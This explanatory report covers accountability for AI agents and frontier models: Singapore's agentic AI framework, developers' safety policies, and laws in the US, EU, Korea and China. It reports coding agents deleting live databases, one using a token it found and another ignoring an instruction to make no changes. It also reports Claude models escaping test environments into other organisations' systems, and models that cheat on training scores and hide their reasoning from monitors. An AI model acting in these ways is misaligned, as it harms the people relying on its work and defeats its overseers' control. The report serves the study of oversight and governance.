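On 22 January 2026, Singapore launched a framework for companies that use AI agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's launch statement, calls it the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wrote the framework and published an expanded version in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out.

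IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes what an agent can do from how freely it can decide what to do. The shop's $100 limit restricts what its agent can do, while a fixed procedure for handling complaints would restrict how freely it can decide. Before using an agent, a company should consider how much harm a mistake could cause, whether anyone could reverse it, and how much sensitive data the agent can access.

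IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs, and enforcing limits through the system instead of relying on written instructions. An agent may delete files even when told not to, unless it has read-only access. Users also shouldn't be able to give an agent powers they don't have themselves.

In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, which sells automation software, sorted its own IT requests into three groups by how serious a mistake would be, whether it could be undone and whether a person could realistically review each step. Whoever set these groups also decided how much human attention every future request would get. The agent handles the safest 60%, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For the next 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes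 security changes.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential stating which employee records the agent can use, the limits on expense claims and the most it can transfer in total. The company's hardware blocks and records any attempt to go outside those terms. If the agent overpaid someone, an investigator could see what the director had authorised. The director would pass the first test of ownership and, by setting new terms every month, much of the second.

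### Does the framework require a named person?

IMDA divides responsibility inside a company among four groups, as an illustration that each company can adapt.

| Group | Suggested responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Leaders, such as board members and department heads | Set goals for agents, permitted uses, limits on data access and the process for escalating problems |
| Product teams | Design, test and monitor agents, and teach people to use them responsibly |
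| Cybersecurity teams | Set basic security requirements and test agents by attacking them |
| Users | Follow the company's policies, attend training and report faults |

The company may also depend on outside suppliers for the model, the platform, the finished agent and the tools it uses. IMDA advises companies to set out each supplier's obligations in contracts and to ask for information about what the agent can do and how it handles data. If a supplier can't provide enough security or control, the company should consider an alternative or limit the agent's tasks. Much the same advice would have applied to TSB when it relied on SABIS and its 85 subcontractors.

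The framework assigns the most important decisions to leaders, but it does not require a company to name a leader for each agent. It recommends giving every agent a unique identity, tied to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department". In the January version, IMDA wrote only that the identity "may need to be tied" to one of these. The newer wording is firmer, but neither a department nor a supervising agent is a person who can be held accountable. If an agent were tied to either, the company would have to trace responsibility upwards to find such a person.

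Two other parts of the framework come closer. In one, IMDA recommends giving users "human contact points who are responsible for the agents", whom they can alert if an agent malfunctions or they dislike a decision. A company could follow this advice by listing a helpdesk whose staff have no control over the agent. The other part is a case study of PwC Singapore, which uses agents to draft sections of internal reports. Its "use case owner" confirms that the use is appropriate, remains accountable for it and ensures suitable human oversight. That person has a clear duty from the start, although the case study doesn't specify whether they can shut the system down.

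Singapore's government is going further with its own agents. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told Parliament on 4 November that GovTech, the government's technology agency, is developing an internal register of agents and the officers responsible for them. "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us," she said. The MP Tin Pei Ling had proposed a national registry where anyone dealing with an agent could check its identity and what it was allowed to do. Lau supported the aim, but the government has not yet decided whether a national registry is necessary.

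GovTech's register would meet the first test of ownership for every agent it listed. An officer would still need regular information about the agent's results and the power to suspend it. More rules may follow, since CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reported in October that the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks for agents.

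### When the agent has to ask

IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. It therefore recommends requiring human approval at certain points, especially before high-stakes or irreversible actions such as deleting data or making a payment. Agents should also need approval when their behaviour is unusual or when they would exceed a limit the user has set, such as a maximum purchase price.

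If the shop required approval for refunds above $50, and 5% of complaints reached that amount, a person would review 100 refunds a day. At three minutes each, the reviews would take a manageable five hours. The other 1,900 complaints would still depend on the goal and limits chosen by the head of customer service.

The framework also recommends checking the reviewers. A company can track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take, because few rejections and very fast approvals may mean they are rubber-stamping. This tracking would have flagged Cigna's reviews, which took 1.2 seconds per claim. If an approval system fails or no supervisor can be reached, the agent should be unable to proceed.

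An approval can also cover much more than the action on the screen. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for that command or project. This saves users from repeatedly approving the same harmless command, but a programmer who clicks once to allow it permanently has moved from in the loop to above it, perhaps without noticing. CodeBuddy reduces the risk by asking again if a later version of an approved command looks suspicious.

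### The deletion of PocketOS's database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The founder, Jeremy Crane, had given the agent a routine task, according to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026). The Cursor agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing.

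The agent ran into a mismatch in the login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an API token (a digital key that lets one program control another) that it had found in a file unrelated to the task. Thirty hours later, Crane was still working to restore service.

Several people and companies had some part in this:

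- **The instruction:** Crane gave the agent its task, which did not call for deleting live data.
- **The permissions:** The token gave the agent its power over the database. Someone had created that token and left it in a file the agent could read, probably without considering what an agent might do with it.
- **The power to stop it:** Beforehand, PocketOS could have kept the token out of reach or stored a backup elsewhere, and Railway could have required a person to confirm the deletion. Once the agent had started, someone would have had to be watching at the right moment.
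- **The answer:** Crane answered to his customers and explained publicly what had happened.

As the founder, Crane had the authority to change almost everything on PocketOS's side, and he answered for the result. But he probably didn't know that a routine test could reach the live database, so he would have failed the third test of ownership. Naming him in a register would not have fixed that unless someone had also checked which keys the agent could find.

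IMDA's framework covers this kind of failure quite well. Limiting the agent's access would have kept the token away from it, and requiring approval before irreversible actions would have given somebody a chance to refuse. But Railway's system, or some other control the agent couldn't get around, would have had to enforce that requirement, because an instruction to ask first might not have been enough.

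A similar incident in July 2025 shows why it matters who controls the system. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, after he had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. Replit supplied the agent and hosted the database, so it could make that change for all its customers. PocketOS depended on Cursor, Anthropic and Railway, none of which controlled the whole system.

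### A company can't blame its software

Courts and lawmakers have begun to reject the idea that the AI itself is responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that customers could apply for a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. Air Canada refused the discount and denied liability for the chatbot's information. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

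The ruling does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. An agent that could issue refunds might raise harder questions, such as whether a customer should have realised that a surprisingly generous offer was a mistake. But the basic reasoning still seems right, because Air Canada chose to put the chatbot on its website and a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another.

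California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies a similar principle to lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. A defendant who developed, modified or used the AI can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The person suing must still prove the rest of their case, and the defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm or that someone else shares the blame.

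AB 316 is useful because an agent's mistake can be hard to trace to one choice. *Accountability, Agency, and the Humans Left Holding the Liability* (2026), a conference talk description from Software Architecture Gathering, mentions decisions that emerge from "a chain of micro-authorisations", none of which looked consequential at the time. At PocketOS, creating the token, leaving it in a file and starting the agent were all small decisions. The law would stop a company from using that chain to blame the agent, but the company could pay damages without working out who made each choice.

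Singapore's cyber and digital agencies warned on 6 November 2026 that people who use their own AI agents may be liable for what those agents do, depending on the circumstances and the law (EconoTimes, *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act*).

### People cheat more when they only set the goal

PocketOS's loss was an accident, but delegating to an agent may also make deliberate wrongdoing easier. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, published in *Nature* in 2025 as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the basic task, participants saw a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number, so they could profit by lying.

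Some participants reported the numbers themselves, while others had a machine do it. One group gave the machine explicit rules, such as which number to report for a roll of three. Another chose the examples it would learn from. A third group set only a goal, using a dial that ran from maximising accuracy to maximising profit.

About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the numbers themselves, compared with about 75% when they had to write explicit rules and between 12% and 16% when they only set a goal. The share for those who chose training examples fell between the rates for rules and goals. The pattern held whether participants had to delegate or could choose to.

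The obvious explanation is that turning a dial towards profit feels less like lying than instructing a machine to report a six after rolling a three. The participants could get the dishonest result without stating it. The head of customer service at the shop might never tell an employee to refuse valid refunds, but could easily tell an agent to keep refund costs as low as possible. Similarly, UnitedHealth's managers reportedly set a target for rehabilitation stays, so nobody had to order a case manager to send a particular patient home early.

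In further studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language to people or to large language models. They did not consistently request more cheating from the models than from people, but the models were much more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Employees can refuse improper orders, and a company may lose that check when it replaces them with agents. Adding warnings to the models' instructions reduced cheating but usually did not eliminate it. The most effective warning explicitly banned cheating in the task.

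The die-roll task can't show how often managers would do the same at work. The sums were small, no identifiable person lost money, and participants did not risk their jobs or a regulator's investigation. They also chose privately within a few minutes, whereas a company's lawyers may review its goals and staff may discuss them in several meetings. Those meetings could prevent a dishonest goal or make it easier for each person to assume that somebody else had objected. The experiments also provide little evidence about managers who set a vague goal in good faith and don't foresee how an agent will pursue it.

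Even so, the difference between 95% and 16% is large enough to take seriously. It suggests that the people above the loop need as much scrutiny as the people in it, because distance from the individual act can weaken their judgment too. A company could require whoever sets an agent's goal to write down what the agent must not do to reach it. The head of customer service would then have to write either that the agent must pay valid refunds or something that would be damaging evidence in court.

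### Reviewing agents wears people down

When the people above the loop set poor goals, a company may depend on its reviewers to catch the resulting mistakes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents make reviewers less likely to do so over time. A person using an agent has to do their own job while following its plan, judging its steps and answering its requests for permission. The agent produces material faster than they can read it, and after enough requests, they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

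Their skills may also fade. A programmer who mostly approves an agent's code writes less code, and so gets less of the practice needed to spot subtle errors. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because operators lose skill in routine work and are then least prepared for an emergency. Mitchell and colleagues summarise the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". The problem could get worse if developers train agents using approvals as a sign of good work, since agents might then learn to produce confident plans that tired people accept.

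This position paper draws some of its evidence from chatbots, essay writing and programmers' descriptions of their own experience. It doesn't measure how much worse people get after a year of supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to supervise agents well with practice.

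They recommend many remedies. One is to have reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, but a similar technique did not help in the heart-sound trial. Planting known errors in an agent's work seems more promising. If the shop planted 20 wrong refunds a month and its reviewers caught eight, the head of customer service would know that their approval provided little protection. The company could also use these figures to monitor and punish employees, as Mitchell and colleagues warn.

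BCG's *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission?* (2025) describes a survey in which 69% of executives said that holding agentic AI accountable requires new management approaches. A survey of opinion can't show which approaches work. The idea of holding an agent accountable is also odd, because switching an agent off does not make anyone at the company answer for giving it the wrong permissions.

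People may do less checking if managers treat the agent as the responsible party. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of more than 1,200 managers, who found 18% fewer errors when AI was presented as an employee. They also assigned individuals nine percentage points less accountability for errors, and the AI eight points more. In the drone experiment, by contrast, people who felt less responsible did not shift the responsibility to the developer.

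The shift could leave junior staff in a difficult position. An employee at the shop might have to defend a refused refund to an angry customer without having set the agent's goal or seen its reasons, which would make them a moral crumple zone. More training would help the employee notice bad refusals but would not give them the power to change the goal. The employee would need to know who set the goal, and that person would need to see the complaints.

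## Frontier AI models: who decides to train and release

The shop's head of customer service can cap refunds at $100, but the agent's capabilities depend largely on the company that trained its model. Frontier models are the most capable AI models at any given time. Their developers decide whether to train a model, whether to let their own staff and agents use it, and whether to release it. These decisions set the terms for every later use. A developer's customers can refuse to buy the model or restrict what it does, but they have no say in these decisions.

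Release is the most visible of these decisions, but a model can cause harm before it is released. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from testing environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. A rule that applied only to releases might not have covered these cases.

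### Who decides inside the companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for handling the most severe risks. The table below draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective 8 July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025 versions).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
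| Who recommends | Internal experts, who draft a Risk Report | A Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders | Teams that write the case for a model's safety |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | Governance bodies, such as internal safety councils |
| Who else can refuse | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, in one situation | Board and its safety committee | Not specified |
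| What the company publishes | Risk Reports every three to six months, with redactions | Test results and safeguards for major releases | Model cards and some safety reports |

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up to choose a majority of the board. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company.

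The board and the Trust have to approve a Risk Report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models would add little to the risks that other companies' models already pose. Requiring extra approval here is sensible, because every developer could make the same argument at once. In other cases, the policy requires only that the two bodies be told of the decision. The board could still overrule a chief executive under ordinary company law, but it would have to take the initiative.

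The policy establishes the post of Responsible Scaling Officer without naming the person who holds it. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer. The officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions and oversees the resources for carrying out the policy, so the post comes close to passing the first two tests of ownership. But giving it to the head of research creates a conflict of interest like that of Uber's safety manager. The policy also has no rule for resolving disagreements between the officer and the chief executive.

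Outsiders may hear about a decision only after it has taken effect. If Anthropic determines that a model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has also begun an experimental wait of 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. If such a model finished training on 1 March, and staff started using it and Anthropic recognised the greater risk that same day, Anthropic could start using it to help build its successor on 15 March, 16 days before the analysis was due.

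Anthropic must commission an external review if a Risk Report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. Since April, the Trust has also been able to request a review and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's (2026) change log. The reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their review could therefore come more than a month after the chief executive and the officer have decided, and it would not bind them.

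OpenAI's board has a broader power to refuse a release. When the company restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, that the board's Safety and Security Committee could require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model met OpenAI's own risk thresholds for release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee at the time. A journalist or an attorney general would therefore know to ask him why the committee had allowed a release. The agreement is less helpful for decisions about training, which happens before a model is ready for release.

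Google DeepMind's framework makes it hardest to identify the person accountable for a decision. A model that reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels can go on general release only after a governance body accepts its safety case, and since September 2025 the company has extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses. Outsiders can't tell from the framework who would have to defend the body's decision, although a group may well notice problems that one executive would miss.

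### What the outside rules require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring that someone be responsible for the decision to train or release a model. The AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to manage "systemic risk", and they can follow the code to show that they do. Under the code's eighth commitment, a developer must define who is responsible for managing these risks at every level of the company and give those people adequate resources.

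The code presumes that a developer has allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, it gives "ownership" of risks to the executives who run the activities that create them, such as the head of research. A different executive, with no responsibility for research or products, must support and monitor the work. That would rule out giving the monitoring job to a chief science officer. The developer must also hold back if it judges the risk unacceptable, but the code lets the company decide which executive makes that judgment.

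Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, and it can order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers are much stronger than anything the Act gives a rejected job applicant. But they don't include approving models before release, and withdrawing a model cannot undo what people have already done with it.

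California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover the company's internal governance, how it reviews risk before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it manages the risks of in-house use. Developers must report serious incidents to the state, and they may not retaliate against staff in safety roles who report a catastrophic danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But the law doesn't require developers to publish the name of the person who approves a release or to get state approval for it.

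New York's RAISE Act was stricter when legislators passed it in June 2025. That version would have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance and banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and the amendments removed the ban. The amended Act is due to take effect in January 2027 and relies mainly on disclosure and incident reports.

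According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. This may explain why the state laws require developers to describe how they decide, but mostly leave the decision to them.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Super intelligence is the administration's term for AI in general. The two-page accord calls for four layers of control:

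- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

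The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. The accord leaves open whether its measures should eventually become laws or regulations.

The board committee is the most promising part of the accord, because it is independent of the executives who want to launch. Making sure that the company fixes a problem could require delaying a release, but the accord, as Mascellino describes it, gives the committee no express power to delay one. The accord also creates no new legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

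### The decision to delay Anthropic's next model

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), also outlined a possible law on frontier AI.

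Amodei wrote that the delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. He wrote that Anthropic had decided to hold its next generation of models to a higher standard than it could meet at the time, and that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. Lotz reports that Anthropic would postpone the training further if necessary.

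If the account is accurate, the delay is a real competitive disadvantage. Amodei pointed out that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival were three months behind, a six-week delay would give up nearly half the lead.

He introduced the decision with the words "We recently decided", so the announcement identifies the company and its spokesman but not everyone who took part. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the decision would most naturally have fallen to Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer. They probably didn't need anyone's approval, because the policy requires approval to go ahead but not to wait.

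No rule required them to wait either. GovAI notes that the first version of the policy, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that approach in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A later revision stated explicitly that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and it chose to do so in November.

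The board could have overruled Amodei, since it can instruct or replace a chief executive. The Trust could have pressured the board through its power to choose directors. Anthropic had become a listed company less than two weeks earlier, so shareholders could object to the lost time. The board, the Trust and shareholders all have more obvious reasons to question a delay that costs money than most outsiders, whom the delay is supposed to protect.

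In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether the announcement might be "safety-washing". The reader suggested that Anthropic could have just finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for the next stage of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would probably lead someone inside the company to blow the whistle.

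Checking this would require the original training schedule, a log of what the computers did between November and January, and the standard the company had to meet before starting. The paragraph announcing the delay does not spell out that standard. Anthropic was more specific internally after an earlier pause, when it moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

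Some outsiders may be able to see such records. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, specialists from other organisations who have much the same access as employees. California's attorney general could act if a developer made a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, and US securities law penalises companies that mislead investors. Anthropic could be punished under these laws for falsely claiming a delay, but nobody could use them to challenge its judgment that six weeks was long enough.

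### What the employees doubted

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published six days before Amodei's essay, the Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026) described a dispute about the same kind of decision. More than two dozen sources told her that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers also feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

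The sources described models that cheat to earn higher scores in training and hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. If this is right, decision-makers face a problem that did not arise in the TSB case. Abarca could have asked SABIS for better evidence, but a model that behaves well only while people watch can make the evidence itself unreliable. The report relies on anonymous sources and doesn't establish what share of employees agree with them.

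OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility starts in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even if that requires sacrifices. Its point about internal models is a good reply to people who would solve the problem by keeping the strongest models inside the companies. Decisions to train a model or use it internally, which outsiders see less of, therefore need at least as much scrutiny as a release.

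Employees are well placed to provide some of that scrutiny. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 of them, lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns. But the policy lets the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model is too dangerous, so an employee who disagrees with them may have no breach to report, though the employee can still argue, resign or go to a journalist.

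More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had already asked the US government, in an open letter, to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). Amodei also signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours.

### Is a visible decision enough?

One view is that Amodei's announcement already provides enough accountability. He put his name to the decision and gave his reasons, which people can hold him to in January. Nobody did this for Robodebt, and investigators had to work out years later who had removed averaging from the Cabinet proposal. A company that decides for itself can also act quickly and go further than any law requires, as neither SB 53 nor the accord would have made Anthropic wait.

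Amodei believes that such choices spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Companies therefore face real consequences for good or bad conduct, although the evidence is Amodei's own experience. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy also draws other companies into racing towards more powerful AI. He considers the highest safety standard in the "Race to the Top" still "woefully inadequate".

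The opposing view is that a visible decision is still discretionary unless the developer must answer for it to an outside body. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) makes this case against Amodei's September essay, which proposed embedded evaluators and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks have supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators invited by a company can lose their access, and if they earn a fraction of what its staff do, they may end up applying for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron's fraud came to light.

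Karpf is right that invited evaluators have little power, but they can still be useful. If the terms of access allowed it, an evaluator who found that the delay was fake could say so publicly, and Anthropic would look worse for having invited them. But this protects the public only if the evaluator is willing to risk their relationship with Anthropic. A legal right of access would remove much of that risk.

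A company's judgment about safety can also change quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some work on its models because of safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 1 September Anthropic had also paused some training, after Claude took unauthorised actions. A responsible company should change course in response to new evidence, but the public depended on the same executives for both decisions, and nobody outside the company could require them to justify carrying on in August.

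The second view is stronger, and Amodei accepts much of it. He wants a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit the speed of development. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with that law. Mowshowitz agrees about liability but doubts that it gives companies enough incentive on its own. Liability also usually applies only after somebody has been harmed.

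An outside forum could require a company to record who decided to proceed with a training run, what standard they applied and what evidence they had. It could then question those people and penalise them or the company if the reasons were poor. It would not have to approve every run. At Anthropic, such a record may be most needed in January, when someone has to judge whether security and alignment are good enough for pretraining to begin.

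## Why frameworks stop short of a name, and the case against one

Anthropic's policy identifies the two posts whose holders decide whether a model is too dangerous, so anyone who wants an explanation knows whom to ask. The other cases in the table below vary a good deal, and two of them, the hiring tool and the triage tool, are hypothetical.

| Case | Who acted on single outcomes | Who set the terms | Anyone named beforehand? | Who bore the consequences |
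|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Software, or staff in the manual version | Officials in two departments, ministers and Cabinet | Ministers and secretaries by office, but nobody for the scheme's legality | Recipients, the state (which paid) and some officials |
| Cigna's PXDX | Company doctors | Muney's team and other company officials | Only the doctor on the denial letter | Patients; Cigna faces a lawsuit |
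| Uber crash | The safety driver | Uber's managers and engineers | A safety manager who also ran operations | Herzberg; the driver, who has a conviction; Uber, which settled |
| Hiring tool under the EU AI Act | Software or recruiters | The retailer and the vendor | Overseers and the vendor's signatory | Rejected applicants; the companies may face fines |
| Triage tool under NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 | Nurses | The hospital's AI committee | People for each task, but nobody for the tool | Patients who waited too long |
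| High-impact AI in US agencies | Agency staff | Agency officials | The official who signs to accept the risk | The agency, which must stop a use that breaks the rules |
| TSB's migration | Not applicable | TSB's board and executives | Abarca | Customers; TSB and Abarca, who both paid fines |
| PocketOS's database | An AI agent | The founder, and whoever left the token within reach | The founder, by position | The founder and his customers |
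| Anthropic's training delay | Not applicable | The chief executive and probably the Responsible Scaling Officer | Both, by post | Anthropic, which loses time |

In every case where something went wrong, more than one person had shaped the terms of the decisions, and the people closest to individual outcomes could seldom change those terms. Organisations paid nearly all the money in these cases.

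The cases differ most in how much expertise, information and influence the named person had. Uber's safety manager had the title but not the expertise or regular information, while Abarca had real influence over when TSB moved its customers. Naming someone didn't prevent the failure in either case. But the regulator at TSB could start with what Abarca had done about the supplier, whereas the Robodebt inquiries first had to establish who had taken averaging out of the Cabinet proposal. The table can't show how often having a named owner prevents a failure, because systems that work well rarely lead to inquiries.

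Some frameworks do require an individual to be named as the owner, including British financial regulation, the US memorandum and Canada's directive on automated decisions.

### South Korea publishes a name, but China's rules don't

South Korea's AI Basic Act and the decree that fills in its details took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 34 in the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) edition covers the responsibilities of companies that offer "high-impact" AI, which can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in fields such as hiring and lending. According to the law firm Shin & Kim (2026), the decree requires these companies to post the names and contact details of the people who manage and supervise the AI, online or at their premises. Baker Botts, another law firm, also lists a named manager among the decree's requirements.

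*President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's online policy tracker, reports instead that the signed decree contains no such duties. This is probably a mistake, because the September 2025 draft already required the supervisor's name (Chambers, *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, 2025), and in December 2025 the science ministry was reported to be keeping the decree largely as drafted (Yoo, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, 2025).

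South Korea therefore does require a publicly visible name in advance. It is less clear that the named person is an owner. Baker Botts explains that a company must define when people can intervene and give them ways to interrupt the AI. A supervisor with that power may still have no say in the cut-off. If a company breaks the rules, the ministry can order it to comply and fine it up to 30 million won (roughly US$20,000) if it ignores the order. According to Shin & Kim, the ministry has also put off most investigations and fines for at least a year. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* called the regulatory side of the draft largely symbolic.

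The person named might also work for the wrong company, because the Act regulates developers and businesses that offer services built on AI but exempts users. A bank that screens loans with AI would have to post a name, but a retailer that buys a hiring tool only to sort its own applicants may count as a user. The public would then learn who supervises the tool at the vendor, but not who set the pass mark at the retailer.

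China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, address companies throughout. In the translation by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), the provider has "primary responsibility for algorithmic security" and must allocate specialised staff. Providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file details with the authorities within ten working days of launch. These details include the provider's name, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment, but no individual's name. The provider also pays any fines, which range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

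The filing process may require more than the rules do. *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?*, Sabio's guide for companies, lists information about responsible personnel among the things a company submits. The public would still not see that information. According to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a local filing guide from the Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau, companies publish a filing number and a description of how the algorithm works and what it is for. A courier who objects to how an app allocates jobs would therefore know only the company, even if the regulator knows which person to contact.

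### Which explanations have evidence behind them

Reasons for a framework to leave out a name are easy to think of, but it is harder to show that any of them influenced the drafting. The Korean consultation helps because companies were commenting on a draft that required a name.

The best-documented reason is that no company in a supply chain has all the evidence. CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, told the ministry that developers often can't see how customers use their models, while customers need technical details that only developers have. The software industry's response, BSA's *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」 시행령(안)에 관한 의견서* (2025), adds that some duties, such as arranging human oversight, are possible only for the company that knows the setting where the AI runs.

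Both descriptions are accurate, and TSB had the same trouble with SABIS. But CCIA used the point to argue about which company should carry the duties. It wanted most of them to fall on the customer, with the developer making "reasonable efforts" to help. An owner's job is harder when the evidence is split between companies, but TSB still had a named owner in Abarca.

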